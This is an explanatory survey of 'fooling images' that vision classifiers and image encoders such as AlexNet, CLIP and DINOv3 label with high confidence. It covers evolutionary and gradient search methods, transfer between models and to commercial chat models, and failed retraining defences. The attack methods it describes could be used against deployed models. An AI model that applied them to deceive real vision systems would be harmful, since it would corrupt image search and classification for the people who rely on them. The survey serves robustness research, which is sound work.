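An archive can also use an embedding, but not as an ordinary grid, because ten levels for each of ten features already make 10 billion cells. A common alternative is to choose a fixed number of reference points, such as 10,000, and assign each solution to the cell around the nearest one. This saves memory, but it doesn't help if most solutions are close to the same few points. Tjanaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Discount Model Search for Quality Diversity Optimization in High-Dimensional Measure Spaces*, call this problem distortion.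 On a ten-feature benchmark designed to produce it, they ran a leading algorithm that generates 540 solutions per round. By the end, each round's 540 solutions landed in only about 30 of the 10,000 cells.

The algorithm gives each cell a threshold and rewards a solution for how far its fitness exceeds that threshold. If two starfish images in a cell with a threshold of 0.70 both have a confidence of 0.90, both get a reward of 0.20, even if one is closer to an unexplored region. Tjanaka and colleagues replace the per-cell thresholds with a small neural network that estimates a threshold for every point. The network might estimate 0.75 for the first image and 0.60 for the second, which is closer to an empty region. The rewards are then 0.15 and 0.30, so the search moves toward the second image.

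This lets the user specify diversity with a set of pictures. In one experiment, the reference points were 10,000 landscape photographs, and the search used an image generator, StyleGAN3, to look for a hiker's face to match each one. It found hikers in thick jackets for mountains and in lighter clothes for beaches. It filled 377 of the archive's 10,000 cells (3.77%), so most landscapes had no hiker. Two versions of MAP-Elites averaged higher coverage, 5.06% and 7.49%, but they used inputs far outside the range that StyleGAN3 had trained on, so higher coverage does not guarantee better images.

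### Searches that require valid inputs

Software testers also use MAP-Elites to find a classifier's mistakes, but they usually want inputs with a right answer. DeepHyperion, a test generator from 2021, evolves handwritten digits that a classifier is likely to misread. Its grid sorts the digits by features such as boldness and slant. It mutates the curves of the pen strokes instead of individual pixels, so the result should still be a digit that people can read. If the classifier reads a bold, slanted 5 as a 6, the tester has found an error and knows what kind of 5 causes it.

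*Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. The search varies 25 numbers that set the object positions, camera, lighting and colours, looking for scenes where the robot fails. If the instruction is to pick up the bowl next to the plate and a mutation puts the two too far apart, a separate program moves them back together.

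The robot tries each scene four times, and the scene's fitness is the robot's failure rate. A scene where it fails all four attempts gets a fitness of 0, because the task may be impossible there. The highest possible fitness is therefore 0.75. A fooling search has no comparable restriction, and it is hard to say what one would be for an image of static.

Zhao and colleagues compute the features for their archive from the robot model's activations. They average the activations of its last hidden layer at the start of each of the four attempts, then reduce the result to two numbers with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the activations vary most. These two numbers determine the scene's cell in a 100 by 100 grid.

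The same method could reward diversity in the features that images activate in a classifier, which the 2014 search did not do. A program could reduce AlexNet's activations just before the last layer to two numbers, use them as the axes of a grid, and keep the best starfish image in each cell. Images in different cells would have different effects inside the network, even if they looked alike. Reducing thousands of activations to two numbers discards most of the information, though, so images in the same cell could still activate different features.

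### Picbreeder without people

Earle and colleagues tested whether a trained model could supply the variety that Picbreeder's human visitors had produced. Most of their experiments used Gemini 2.5 Pro. In each session, the model started from random CPPNs or from a published image, chose parents for 20 generations and published one result. A run had 2,000 sessions, and they repeated each experiment six times.

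They measured variety by picking 100 images as far apart as possible in an embedding and calculating the smallest radius at which spheres around those 100 would include every image. A larger radius means a more varied archive. They did this with embeddings of the images to measure visual coverage, and with embeddings of one-sentence captions that Gemini wrote to measure semantic coverage.

| Who selects | Visual coverage | Semantic coverage |
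|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.612 | 0.692 |
| Gemini | 0.614 | 0.696 |
| Gemini, with 25% random choices | 0.638 | 0.717 |
| Gemini, with 1,000 personalities | 0.665 | 0.734 |
| Human visitors | 0.681 | 0.730 |

On its own, Gemini produced hardly more variety than random choice, although its images looked more like common objects. It tended to publish dozens of near-copies of the same form. Replacing a quarter of its selection steps with random ones helped, and so did giving it a different personality at the start of each session, from a list of 1,000 written by another language model. Using only ten personalities didn't improve visual coverage. With one of the ten, Gemini looked for the dry red of terracotta clay and filled part of the archive with almost identical red squares.

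With 1,000 personalities, semantic coverage was about the same as for the human archive. But 10 to 20% of the images were dense, mostly grey patterns that depicted nothing in particular, and these were almost absent from the other experiments. Earle and colleagues suspect that they act on Gemini much as fooling images act on a classifier. If Gemini describes one such pattern as a feather and a very similar one as a cathedral, semantic coverage rises. They suggest captioning the same image several times to see whether the descriptions agree.

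## Whether fooling carries over to other networks, retrained networks and image encoders

In most of these experiments, the same classifier guided the search for an image and gave the image its final score. This leaves open whether an image that fools one network also fools another and, if it doesn't, whether a new search can fool the second network. For example, GoogLeNet might not be fooled by any image evolved for AlexNet, but still be just as easy to fool with images evolved for GoogLeNet.

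If the same image fools many networks, people can make fooling images on a public network and use them against a private one. If new searches keep finding images that fool a retrained network, training it to reject old fooling images won't protect it for long.

### The same image on a second network

Nguyen and colleagues evolved CPPN images for one network, A, and showed them to another, B, then did the reverse. In the first pairs they tried, A and B had the same architecture and training data and differed only in their random initial weights.

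| | Two digit networks | Two ImageNet networks |
|---|---|---|
| Images evolved for each network | 300 | 1,000 |
| Same top label from both networks | 46.0% | 64.4% |
| Same top label, with at least 99% confidence from both | 27.3% | 6.1% |
| Matching images that scored higher on the network they evolved for | 92.2% | 96.6% |

B agreed with A well above chance, which would be 10% of the time on the digit images and 0.1% on the ImageNet images. But B was usually less confident than A, and few of the ImageNet images reached 99% confidence on both.

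The images may be less specialised than the 6.1% suggests, because many of them had probably never reached 99% on A. In the main AlexNet runs, the median was 88.11%, so fewer than half of the champions passed 99%. If A and B were similar to that network, more than 12% of the images that passed 99% on A also did so on B, and the true share could be much higher. Most digit images had reached 99.99% on their own network, which would help explain why more of them stayed above 99% on the other.

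Images evolved for 9, 6 and 2 fooled both digit networks most often. Independent runs had produced similar designs for each of these digits, which suggests that the two networks had learned some of the same features.

AlexNet and GoogLeNet have different architectures but were trained on the same photographs. AlexNet gave the same top label as GoogLeNet to 20.7% of the images evolved for GoogLeNet, and GoogLeNet matched AlexNet's top label on 17.3% of the images evolved for AlexNet. These rates are less than a third of the rate for two copies of one architecture, but around 200 times the chance rate. AlexNet misclassifies 42.6% of photographs and GoogLeNet 31.3%, so the two networks also label many photographs differently, and a perfect match on the evolved images was unlikely.

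The three researchers told NVIDIA in an interview that a colleague, Dileep George, pointed an image-recognition app on his phone at fooling images on a laptop screen, and the images fooled the app too. The app had its own network, and the phone's camera changed the angle, scale and lighting. The result is impressive for images evolved on AlexNet, but the interview doesn't include how many images he tried or how many failed.

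All of these tests used CPPN images. The images of static from the direct encoding may carry over less well, but Nguyen and colleagues don't report testing this.

### An average of three networks

Nguyen and colleagues also ran a new search against three networks at once: AlexNet, GoogLeNet and CaffeNet, a slightly modified AlexNet. An image's fitness was its mean confidence across the three. After 4,000 generations, 231 of the 1,000 classes had an image with a mean of at least 90%, and the median was 65.2%.

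An image with a mean confidence of 90% must have fooled all three networks. The three confidences add up to 270%, and two can total at most 200%, so the lowest is at least 70%. A mean of 65.2% doesn't show that all three were fooled, because two networks at 97.8% and one at 0% would produce it. Since CaffeNet and AlexNet are so similar, the search could have done well in many classes by fooling those two and failing on GoogLeNet. Using the lowest confidence as the fitness would have ruled this out.

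Averaging three networks made the search harder, or at least slower. Against AlexNet alone, the median was 88.11%, although that search ran for 1,000 more generations. In the interview, the researchers say that neither ensembles nor retraining helped. Their published results are slightly better than that for ensembles, and much better for one of the two retraining experiments.

### Adding a class for fooling images

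Nguyen and colleagues retrained networks with an extra class for fooling images, which gave them a way to answer "none of these". They used this procedure:

1. Train network 1 on the original dataset.
2. Evolve CPPN images that network 1 assigns to its classes with high confidence.
3. Add a sample of these images to the training set, all with the new label "fooling image".
4. Train network 2 on the enlarged dataset.
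5. Evolve new images against network 2, add a sample to the same class, and continue with network 3.

The sample included images from the first and last generations of many runs, so the new class contained simple CPPN patterns that evolution had not yet improved.

For MNIST, they began with 6,000 fooling images, about as many as there are of each digit, and added 1,000 in every later round. By network 15, the training set contained 19,000 fooling images, or 24% of the total. A new search against that network still produced images with a median confidence of 99.15%. The median had dropped to 72.52% for network 4 and 76.13% for network 7, but it recovered in the next round both times and was above 97% for all the other networks. The error rate on real digits stayed close to 1% throughout, so the networks were still learning to classify digits well.

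Retraining did make the ImageNet network harder to fool. Nguyen and colleagues added 9,000 fooling images, about seven times the number of photographs in a typical class, because retraining without this surplus had not prevented fooling. They trained network 2 for 450,000 steps of 256 images each, or about 88 passes through the dataset, which took ten days on one graphics processor. The median confidence reached by CPPN search fell from 88.1% on network 1 to 11.7% in a new search on network 2. Both networks misclassified 42.6% of the original test photographs, so retraining did not reduce accuracy.

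Nguyen and colleagues suspect that it is easier to distinguish CPPN images from photographs than from handwritten digits. This is plausible, because digits and CPPN patterns are both simple arrangements of light and dark, while photographs have fine texture that a small CPPN can't produce.

To check what network 2 had learned, the researchers gave it 70 recognisable CPPN images from Picbreeder. It put 45 of them (64%) in the fooling class, although its training set had contained nothing like them. So it had learned the general look of CPPN images, not just the patterns that had fooled network 1. This would explain why the new search scored low, since every image the search could produce had that look.

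It also means that many images were wrongly labelled "fooling images", because people can recognise what a good Picbreeder image shows. A network that has learned to detect the style of CPPN images may still be fooled by static or by images made with gradient ascent. Nguyen and colleagues don't report testing the retrained network on either kind, and they retrained the ImageNet network only once.

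### Retraining only the last layer

In 2025, Gupta and colleagues repeated the retraining experiment on AlexNet, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16. They added a class of 10,000 training images, about as many as in 2014, and ran three kinds of search against the retrained networks: CPPNs with the original budget, the direct encoding with the extended budget, and SPOOF, their hill climber, which adds dots to a black canvas. The table compares the median confidences and success rates.

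| Classifier | Search | Median before | Median after | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | CPPN | 90.81% | 83.97% | 93.44% | 90.91% |
| AlexNet | Direct | 99.91% | 99.72% | 99.14% | 98.96% |
| AlexNet | SPOOF | 96.85% | 97.24% | 89.12% | 92.57% |
| ResNet-50 | CPPN | 51.62% | 60.05% | 87.00% | 82.34% |
| ResNet-50 | Direct | 79.51% | 2.60% | 96.44% | 35.40% |
| ResNet-50 | SPOOF | 98.02% | 99.72% | 96.04% | 94.15% |
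| ViT-B/16 | CPPN | 79.48% | 75.42% | 93.94% | 93.23% |
| ViT-B/16 | Direct | 99.49% | 99.95% | 100% | 100% |
| ViT-B/16 | SPOOF | 99.61% | 99.99% | 100% | 100% |

Retraining had a large effect in only one of the nine cases, the direct search on ResNet-50. Gupta and colleagues conclude that retraining offers "no meaningful resilience", which fits the other eight cases. However, their experiment was a weaker test of retraining than the 2014 one.

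They changed only the last layer and kept all the earlier weights fixed. The earlier layers turn an image into a list of features $h$, and the last layer computes each class's logit as a weighted sum of them:

$$z_c = w_c \cdot h + b_c$$

Retraining only the last layer changes the weights $w_c$ and the constants $b_c$, but not the features of any image. The network can therefore learn to reject fooling images only if some weighted sum of its existing features separates them from photographs. If all the layers can change, the network can also develop new features, such as one that responds to unnaturally smooth colour gradients.

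The new fooling class also adds only one term to the softmax denominator. Suppose an old fooling image has a logit of 15 for starfish, 18 for the fooling class and 0 for everything else. Its starfish confidence is only 4.7%. To reach 99%, a new search needs an image whose starfish logit is 4.6 higher than its fooling-class logit. The search faces a similar task when it separates one dog breed from another, and the table shows that it usually succeeded.

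The two studies are easiest to compare on the CPPN search against AlexNet. Retraining every layer lowered the median from 88.1% to 11.7% in the 2014 study, while retraining only the last layer for ten passes lowered it from 90.81% to 83.97% in the 2025 study. The networks, encodings and numbers of fooling images were similar, so the amount of retraining is the most likely reason for the difference. Retraining only the last layer can be enough, as it was for ResNet-50, presumably because that network's features already distinguished evolved static from photographs.

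SPOOF's results before and after retraining also aren't directly comparable, because Gupta and colleagues gave it 150,000 queries per class against the retrained networks, three times as many as against the originals. They raised the limit because the confidence scores of its images were still rising when the original queries ran out. The other two searches got no extra queries. SPOOF's higher medians after retraining therefore don't show that retraining was useless, and on ResNet-50 its success rate fell slightly even with the extra queries. Running SPOOF with 150,000 queries on the original networks would separate the effect of retraining from that of the longer search.

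A fairer test of the defence would retrain every layer of a modern network on several kinds of fooling image, then attack it with a kind it had not trained on. If the network had only learned to recognise black canvases with dots, for instance, a search that starts from a white canvas might still fool it.

### Encoders without a fixed list of classes

An image encoder turns a picture into an embedding and has no list of classes. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, pairs an image encoder with a text encoder. Training moves the embedding of each picture close to that of its caption. To search a collection for "a photo of a starfish", a program computes the caption's embedding and finds the images with the most similar embeddings.

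The usual measure is cosine similarity. If $g(x)$ is the embedding of image $x$ and $f(c)$ is that of caption $c$, it is

$$s(x, c) = \frac{g(x) \cdot f(c)}{\|g(x)\|\,\|f(c)\|}$$

The highest possible value is 1, but in practice CLIP gives a well-matched picture and caption only about 0.3.

Unlike softmax confidences, these scores don't have to add up to a fixed total, so one image can be highly similar to any number of captions. Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023) looked for such images in *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints* and named them CLIPMasterPrints, after synthetic fingerprints that match many people's fingerprints.

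For a set $C$ of captions, their search minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\min_{c \in C} s(x, c)$$

which amounts to raising the image's worst score. An image with a similarity of 0.60 to nine captions and 0.10 to the tenth has an average of 0.55, but its worst score is 0.10, so the search keeps working on the tenth caption. This is the rule that the average of three networks lacked.

Freiberger and colleagues tried three ways of searching:

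- **Gradient descent from noise.** The program starts with a random image and takes 1,000 steps, each of which changes the pixels in the direction that raises the lowest similarity. This requires CLIP's weights.
- **Gradient descent from a picture.** The program starts with an existing image and keeps every pixel value within 15 levels, out of 255, of the original. The result looks like the original with some visible flaws, so it is closer to an adversarial example than to a fooling image. This also requires the weights.
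- **Evolution.** The program evolves a short description of an image, and a separate network, the decoder from Stable Diffusion, turns the description into pixels. It needs only CLIP's similarity scores.

Like the CPPN approach, the evolutionary method uses a genome that is smaller than the image, and each number in it affects many pixels. For a 336 by 336 image, the genome has 7,056 numbers, while the image has 338,688. The algorithm, CMA-ES, draws about 31 candidates per round from a bell-shaped probability distribution, then shifts and reshapes the distribution towards the better ones. Over 18,000 rounds, it draws about 558,000 candidates.

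The first set of targets was the titles and artists of ten famous paintings, including the *Mona Lisa* and *Guernica*, and the second was 25 randomly chosen ImageNet classes. The table shows each image's similarity to the ten titles, then the share of test photographs that scored lower for their own class than the image did.

| Method | Similarity to the ten titles | Photographs beaten, 25 targeted classes | Photographs beaten, 975 other classes |
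|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, from noise | 0.54–0.55 | 99.92% | 87.3% |
| Gradient, from a picture | 0.45–0.49 | 99.76% | 88.63% |
| Evolution | 0.32–0.38 | 97.92% | 74.02% |

All three images scored higher than the real paintings, whose similarities to their own titles were 0.27 to 0.33. The evolved image's margin was small, and for *Las Meninas* it disappears when the scores are rounded to two decimals. Of the 1,250 test photographs in the 25 classes, only one scored higher than the image that gradient descent made from noise, and 26 scored higher than the evolved image.

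The images also scored well for classes that the search had not targeted. To find out whether related meanings explained this, Freiberger and colleagues made images for half of the terms under a general word such as "dog" or "vegetable", and tested them on the other half. The scores for the untargeted terms were usually only slightly lower. Scores fell slowly as the number of targeted classes grew, and even an image optimised for all 1,000 classes at once scored at least as high as most photographs.

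A CLIPMasterPrint fools a system that scores captions one at a time, as an image search does. The danger is that one uploaded picture could become the top result for many different searches. The same picture would not necessarily get high confidence from a classifier. If it were equally similar to ten captions, a softmax over them would give each one 10%.

Freiberger and colleagues also fooled models other than CLIP's vision transformers. A version of CLIP with a convolutional image encoder was somewhat harder to fool, and the images from the search scored about as high as real photographs. On BLIP and SigLIP, two newer models that also match images with text, the images scored well above photographs. The researchers ran a new search against each model, so the results don't show whether one image would fool several of them.

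### Old and new images against a modified CLIP

In one attempted defence, Freiberger and colleagues shifted all image embeddings and all text embeddings towards each other, since CLIP places them in separate regions. The old image from gradient descent had beaten 99.92% of photographs, but beat only 3.2% after the shift. The old evolved image fell from 97.92% to 1.28%. New searches against the shifted model produced images that beat 63.2% of photographs with gradient descent from noise and 38.64% with evolution. The shift therefore protected against new searches too, but far less than the test with old images suggested.

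The other attempt, similar to adding a "fooling image" class, was to retrain CLIP on ImageNet with a special text label for images unlike any photograph. Each training batch included a random noise image and a fooling image, both with this label. After every training step, one round of CMA-ES adapted the fooling image to the changed network, so the search and the training competed.

The retrained model gave low scores to noise and to the original fooling image. But when Freiberger and colleagues evolved a new image from scratch, it scored about as high as the average photograph. The label had not made CLIP any more resistant to the new image, even though the training included a search that kept adapting. However, the training made only one pass through the data and changed the weights very little, so a longer run might have achieved more.

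They also trained a separate network to detect images made by altering existing pictures with gradient descent. It distinguished these from unaltered pictures with 99.01% accuracy. The altered images in the test came from the same search method as those used in training, and that search had not tried to evade the detector. Given the retraining experiments, the detector might be less accurate against a search that did.

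### A few dots on a white canvas

Unlike a CLIPMasterPrint, which matches many captions, the images that Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026) searched for in *SPOOK* match one chosen target better than any other. Their search adapts SPOOF to encoders. It uses similarity to the target instead of confidence, starts from a white canvas instead of a black one, and never changes the same value twice. Each target gets 50,000 queries.

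The two encoders tested were OpenCLIP and DINOv3. OpenCLIP is an open version of CLIP, and its targets were captions. DINOv3 was trained on images alone and has no text encoder, so its targets were prototypes. The prototype for starfish, for example, is the average embedding of the 50 starfish photographs in the ImageNet validation set.

With no softmax to turn the scores into probabilities, success depends on rank. If $z_j$ is the image's similarity to target $j$, the rank of the intended target $i$ is

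$$r_i = 1 + \left|\{\, j \neq i : z_j > z_i \,\}\right|$$

or one more than the number of targets that score higher. There were 1,000 targets in each setting.

| | OpenCLIP, ImageNet captions | OpenCLIP, Flickr30k captions | DINOv3, ImageNet prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean similarity, blank canvas | 0.18 | 0.18 | −0.04 |
| Mean similarity, SPOOK image | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| Mean similarity, real photograph | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.58 |
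| Intended target ranked first | 94.1% | 87.6% | 85.8% |
| Intended target in top five | 98.5% | 95.8% | 94.9% |
| Colour values changed | 0.29% | 0.28% | 0.61% |

Each Flickr30k target averages the captions of one photograph, such as one of a girl kneeling in front of a bucket of mud, so the search could match detailed descriptions as well as class names. In each setting it changed about 420 to 920 of the canvas's 150,528 colour values, and the result usually looked like a white page with a few coloured dots.

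DINOv3 was vulnerable even though it was trained without text. This matters because CLIP's weakness might have come from being trained to put images and text in the same space. Larger versions of DINOv3 were harder to fool. The intended target ranked first for 96.5% of images on the small version, 85.8% on the medium one and 72.5% on the large one. Three sizes are too few to establish a trend, and every size received the same number of queries.

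For OpenCLIP, captions were much easier targets than image embeddings. When the search targeted image embeddings on ImageNet, the intended embedding ranked first in only 27.8% of cases. Targeting the caption and the image together gave 74.0%.

### Controls for the dots and the canvas

Gupta and colleagues tested whether any few hundred dots on a blank canvas might be highly, if unpredictably, similar to something. They made control images with exactly as many changed values as each SPOOK image, but with random positions and colours. The intended target ranked first for 0.1% of these controls, the chance rate for 1,000 targets, and its median rank was close to 500. The similarity to the target therefore depends on the particular dots, and finding them takes a search.

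The canvas matters too. These are the shares of images for which the intended target ranked first:

| Starting canvas | OpenCLIP, ImageNet captions | DINOv3, ImageNet prototypes |
|---|---|---|
| White | 94.1% | 85.8% |
| Black | 35.3% | 69.4% |
| Random static | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Starting from black had worked better than starting from white on classifiers, so neither colour is best in general. The search failed completely when it started from static, and on OpenCLIP it accepted changes to only about 0.03% of the values. Changing a single value has little influence among 150,000 random ones.

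SPOOK's failure when it started from static is better evidence about its search method than about whether the encoders can be fooled by images that began as static. Freiberger and colleagues' gradient search also started from a random image and reached a similarity of 0.54 to all ten painting titles, but it used CLIP's weights and could change every pixel at once.

### Transfer and small changes to the image

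SPOOK images hardly ever worked on a second encoder. DINOv3 ranked the intended target first for only 0.6% of the images made for OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16 encoder, and that encoder did so for 0.2% of the images made for DINOv3. Even between two versions of OpenCLIP that differ mainly in the size of the squares they cut the image into, the rates were 1.1% and 0.4%. All four rates are above the chance rate of 0.1%, but by about one percentage point at most.

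By contrast, 17 to 21% of CPPN images kept their top label when transferred between AlexNet and GoogLeNet. Broad stripes and grids may resemble features that many networks learn from photographs, while the effect of exact dot positions may depend on peculiarities of one encoder. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to test this explanation. A better comparison would run SPOOF and a CPPN search against the same classifier and test both sets of images on a second one.

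The images are also fragile. Gupta and colleagues applied ordinary image operations to those for 64 of the ImageNet captions and measured how often OpenCLIP still ranked the intended target first.

| Operation | Intended target ranked first |
|---|---|
| None | 93.8% |
| JPEG compression, quality 75 | 14.1% |
| Slight blur | 18.8% |
| Cropping to the central 90% | 4.7% |

Many websites compress or resize uploaded pictures, which would stop most of these images from fooling a network. Photographing a screen would presumably do the same, so the success of the CPPN images in the phone anecdote probably wouldn't extend to dots. Freiberger and colleagues' images were also sensitive to changes, and blurring any 75-by-75-pixel part of one lowered its similarity by 0.1 to 0.2. A search could try to produce images that survive compression or cropping by scoring each candidate after those changes,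 but these experiments scored only the exact image.

### Blending a dotted canvas with a photograph

Gupta and colleagues also asked whether a SPOOK image might be a very faint version of a real picture, with traces of the object that people can't see. They blended each one with a photograph of its target:

$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_{\text{SPOOK}} + t\,x_{\text{photo}}$$

At $t = 0$ this is the dotted canvas and at $t = 1$ it is the photograph. In between, the similarity to the target, an Irish water spaniel, often dropped sharply as soon as some of the photograph appeared, and rose again only as the photograph became dominant. If both images contained the same evidence for the target, the similarity should have stayed high throughout. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the photograph matches the target through the object's natural appearance, while the canvas matches it through features unrelated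 to the object.

The conclusion seems right, but the drop in similarity supports it less than it appears to. A half-and-half blend halves the contrast of every dot and puts a detailed picture behind it. Slight blur stops most SPOOK images from working, and the search fails on a busy background, so the similarity would probably have dropped however the dots had produced it. A useful control would be to blend each dotted canvas with a photograph of something unrelated. If the similarity fell just as fast, the drop would reflect the fragility of the dots and be little evidence of how the encoder represents spaniels.

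### Multimodal chat models

No published study appears to have tested fooling images on the multimodal chat models now in use. The closest experiments start from photographs. According to *Laundering AI Authority*, adversarial examples made on public CLIP models carry over reliably to commercial chat models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) describes an evolutionary attack on three smaller vision-language models, in which an altered picture makes a model mistake one object for another across several tasks. In both cases the altered picture still looks like the original to a person, so it is not a fooling image.

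It is surprising that fooling carries over from CLIP, given SPOOK's weak transfer between encoders. Some of the difference may come from the dots, which are unusually fragile. A search that raised the lowest similarity across several encoders might find fooling images that carry over better, as the search against three classifiers did for those three.

A chat model can also decline to name an object, which AlexNet could not do. *Know What You do Not Know* (2025) gives an example with GPT-4V, an older model. When asked what was on a sheep in a photograph, GPT-4V correctly answered that there was an ear tag. As the researchers added noise, its answers became confused, and finally it described multicoloured noise and said that it could not identify the details. Claude, shown an increasingly blurred photograph of a bridge in Kyoto, kept answering but gave more general or incorrect locations.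 Neither picture came from a search for a high score, so the refusal doesn't show that GPT-4V would resist a fooling image. AlexNet, which evolved static can fool with high confidence, is seldom fooled that way by random noise.

Researchers could first show a chat model the existing 1,000 CPPN champions, asking it to describe what each one depicts and then to choose a label from the ImageNet list. Evolving new images would require a numerical score, such as the probability that the model answers "starfish". Commercial services don't always provide one, and 50,000 queries per image would be slow and expensive. Models with public weights would avoid both problems.

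## Why classifiers are confident about such images

The leading explanation that Nguyen and colleagues offer for the high scores is that AlexNet and LeNet are discriminative models. Such a model learns $p(y|x)$, the probability of each label $y$ given an image $x$. A generative model also learns $p(x)$, which measures how probable the image itself is among images of the kind the model trained on. Their argument has four steps:

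1. A discriminative classifier divides the whole space of possible images among its classes, including the parts where it had no training images.
2. The region that belongs to a class can be far larger than the part its training images occupy.
3. An image deep inside a region, far from the boundary with any other class, can get high confidence even if it is nothing like the training images.
4. A generative model would give such an image a low $p(x)$, so a program could discount the classifier's confidence.

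They could not test the last step in 2014, because the generative models of the time did not scale to images as large as ImageNet's.

### Large regions do not guarantee high confidence

The claim about large regions follows almost entirely from arithmetic. Almost all possible images look like static, and a classifier that always ranks one of 1,000 classes first assigns every image to some class, so the average class gets a thousandth of all possible images. All possible photographs of starfish would make up a vanishingly small part of that share.

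High confidence doesn't follow from this. A classifier could rank starfish first for a patch of static and still give it only 0.11%, with the other classes just behind. One kind of network does respond roughly like this. A radial basis function (RBF) network computes each logit from the distances between the image and its stored examples $x_l$:

$$f_k(x) = \sum_l \alpha_{kl}\, e^{-\gamma \|x - x_l\|^2}$$

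When an image is far from every stored example, all the exponentials are close to 0, so all the logits are too, and softmax gives each of the $K$ classes a probability of about $1/K$. When Goodfellow and colleagues gave random noise to an RBF network trained on MNIST, it never assigned more than 50% to any digit. A softmax regression, a linear classifier, assigned more than 50% to a digit for 59.8% of the noise images, with an average confidence of 70.8% on those mistakes.

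Both are discriminative models, so learning only $p(y|x)$ allows misplaced confidence but does not cause it. Depth isn't the cause either, since the linear classifier has none. Requiring the probabilities to add up to 1 accounts for some of the misplaced confidence. The deep network that was more than 50% confident on 98.35% of the noise images was that confident on 68% after Goodfellow and colleagues replaced softmax with a separate yes-or-no output for each digit. This is still most of the images, even though the network could now output "no" for all ten digits.

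Each unit in an RBF network responds only near a stored example, so it is of little use for recognizing a starfish in a new position. Goodfellow and colleagues tried to train deep RBF networks, but every model non-linear enough to resist fooling fitted even its training data badly.

### How small contributions add up

Goodfellow and colleagues argue that ordinary networks are easy to fool because they behave too much like linear classifiers. In a linear classifier, each pixel value adds its own weighted amount to the lead of one class over another. Suppose the weights have an average magnitude $m$ and a program moves each of the $n$ values by $\epsilon$ in the direction that favours the target class. The lead then grows by

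$$\epsilon\, m\, n$$

With $m = 0.01$, changing each value by 1% of the brightness range, which is too small to see in any single value, produces a lead of only 0.08 for an MNIST image with 784 values. For a colour image with 150,528 values, the same change produces a lead of 15.1, well above the 4.6 needed for 99% confidence between two classes.

If every value instead moves up or down by 1% at random, most of the effects cancel, and the lead typically changes by about $\epsilon m \sqrt{n}$, or 0.04. Coordinated changes are therefore nearly 400 times as effective as random ones at this size. This would explain why AlexNet is seldom highly confident about random static, while a search that keeps only the helpful changes can reach 99% confidence. The search can also change the values by much more than 1%.

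Goodfellow and colleagues checked whether a deep network behaves this way by moving an image of a handwritten 4 steadily along one such direction and recording all ten logits. The logits followed nearly straight lines with a few bends. The wrong predictions persisted over a wide range of step sizes and became more extreme as the image became unrecognizable.

Two later works dispute the linear account of adversarial examples. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) constructs two classes of 100 by 100 pixel images that a linear classifier separates perfectly. The usual attack on this classifier produces genuine members of the other class instead of adversarial examples. Linearity in many dimensions is therefore not enough to produce adversarial examples, and whether they occur also depends on the data. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*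 (2019) calculates exactly where a network's output bends along a line. Adversarial directions had more bends than random ones, the opposite of what the linear account predicts.

The second result counts against the claim that a network is exactly linear around an image. It is weaker evidence against the idea that contributions accumulate, because a line with many slight bends can still rise steadily. Neither work tested fooling images, which may be far from any photograph.

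### What happens far from the training images

Many networks use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which returns its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) prove that the confidence of these networks approaches 100% as an input moves along almost any straight line away from the origin (the point where every input value is 0). The proof covers convolutional and residual networks as well as simpler ones, and goes as follows.

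Each ReLU is either on, passing its input along unchanged, or off. As long as the same units are on, the whole network reduces to a single linear formula, $f(x) = Vx + a$. The inputs that turn on the same units form a region with flat sides, and there are finitely many regions. Each region is convex, so a straight line that leaves it can't come back.

Now multiply an input $x$ by a growing number $\alpha$. The point $\alpha x$ moves outward along a ray. It can visit each region only once, so after a limited number of crossings it must stay in the same region for good. From there on, the logit of class $k$ is

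$$z_k = \alpha\,(v_k \cdot x) + a_k$$

where $v_k$ is row $k$ of $V$. This is a straight line with slope $v_k \cdot x$. If $k^*$ is the class with the steepest slope, its lead over any other class $l$ is

$$\alpha\,(v_{k^*} - v_l)\cdot x + a_{k^*} - a_l$$

The first term grows without limit and the constants stay the same, so every lead eventually becomes as large as one likes. The confidence is

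$$p_{k^*} = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{l \neq k^*} e^{-\text{lead over } l}}$$

and tends to 1 as the exponentials shrink to 0. The theorem excludes inputs for which two classes tie for the steepest slope. It also requires that no two rows of $V$ be identical, which Hein and colleagues think a normally trained network would hardly ever violate.

Suppose a ray has reached its last region and the three logits there are $2\alpha$, $\alpha + 3$ and $0.5\alpha + 1$.

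| $\alpha$ | Logits | Highest confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 4, 1.5 | 82.1% (class 2) |
| 3 | 6, 6, 2.5 | 49.3% (tie) |
| 5 | 10, 8, 3.5 | 88.0% (class 1) |
| 10 | 20, 13, 6 | 99.9% (class 1) |

Confidence can fall temporarily as one class overtakes another, but it must eventually rise. Dividing all the logits by a constant before softmax is a common way to make networks less confident, but it only delays this rise because the gaps between the largest logit and the others still grow with $\alpha$.

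### Why the theorem does not settle the matter for images

Pixel values are bounded, so an image can move outward only so far. If values run from 0 to 1, a 224 by 224 colour image can be at most a distance of 194 from uniform mid-grey, and it is that far away only if every value is 0 or 1. A photograph whose values typically differ from mid-grey by a quarter of the range is at a distance of 97, and random static is at about 112.

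A nearly blank black canvas is thus only about twice as far out as such a photograph, and static is hardly further out than the photograph. Yet ViT-B/16 gave near-certain labels to both kinds of image in the experiments by Gupta and colleagues. The theorem also doesn't cover ViT-B/16, because a transformer's attention layers multiply quantities that all depend on the image, so its output isn't made up of linear pieces.

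The theorem also does not determine which class the network will be confident in. A search for an image that the network classifies as a starfish needs a direction in which the starfish logit rises faster than all the others, and the proof does not guarantee that each of the 1,000 classes has such a direction within the allowed input range.

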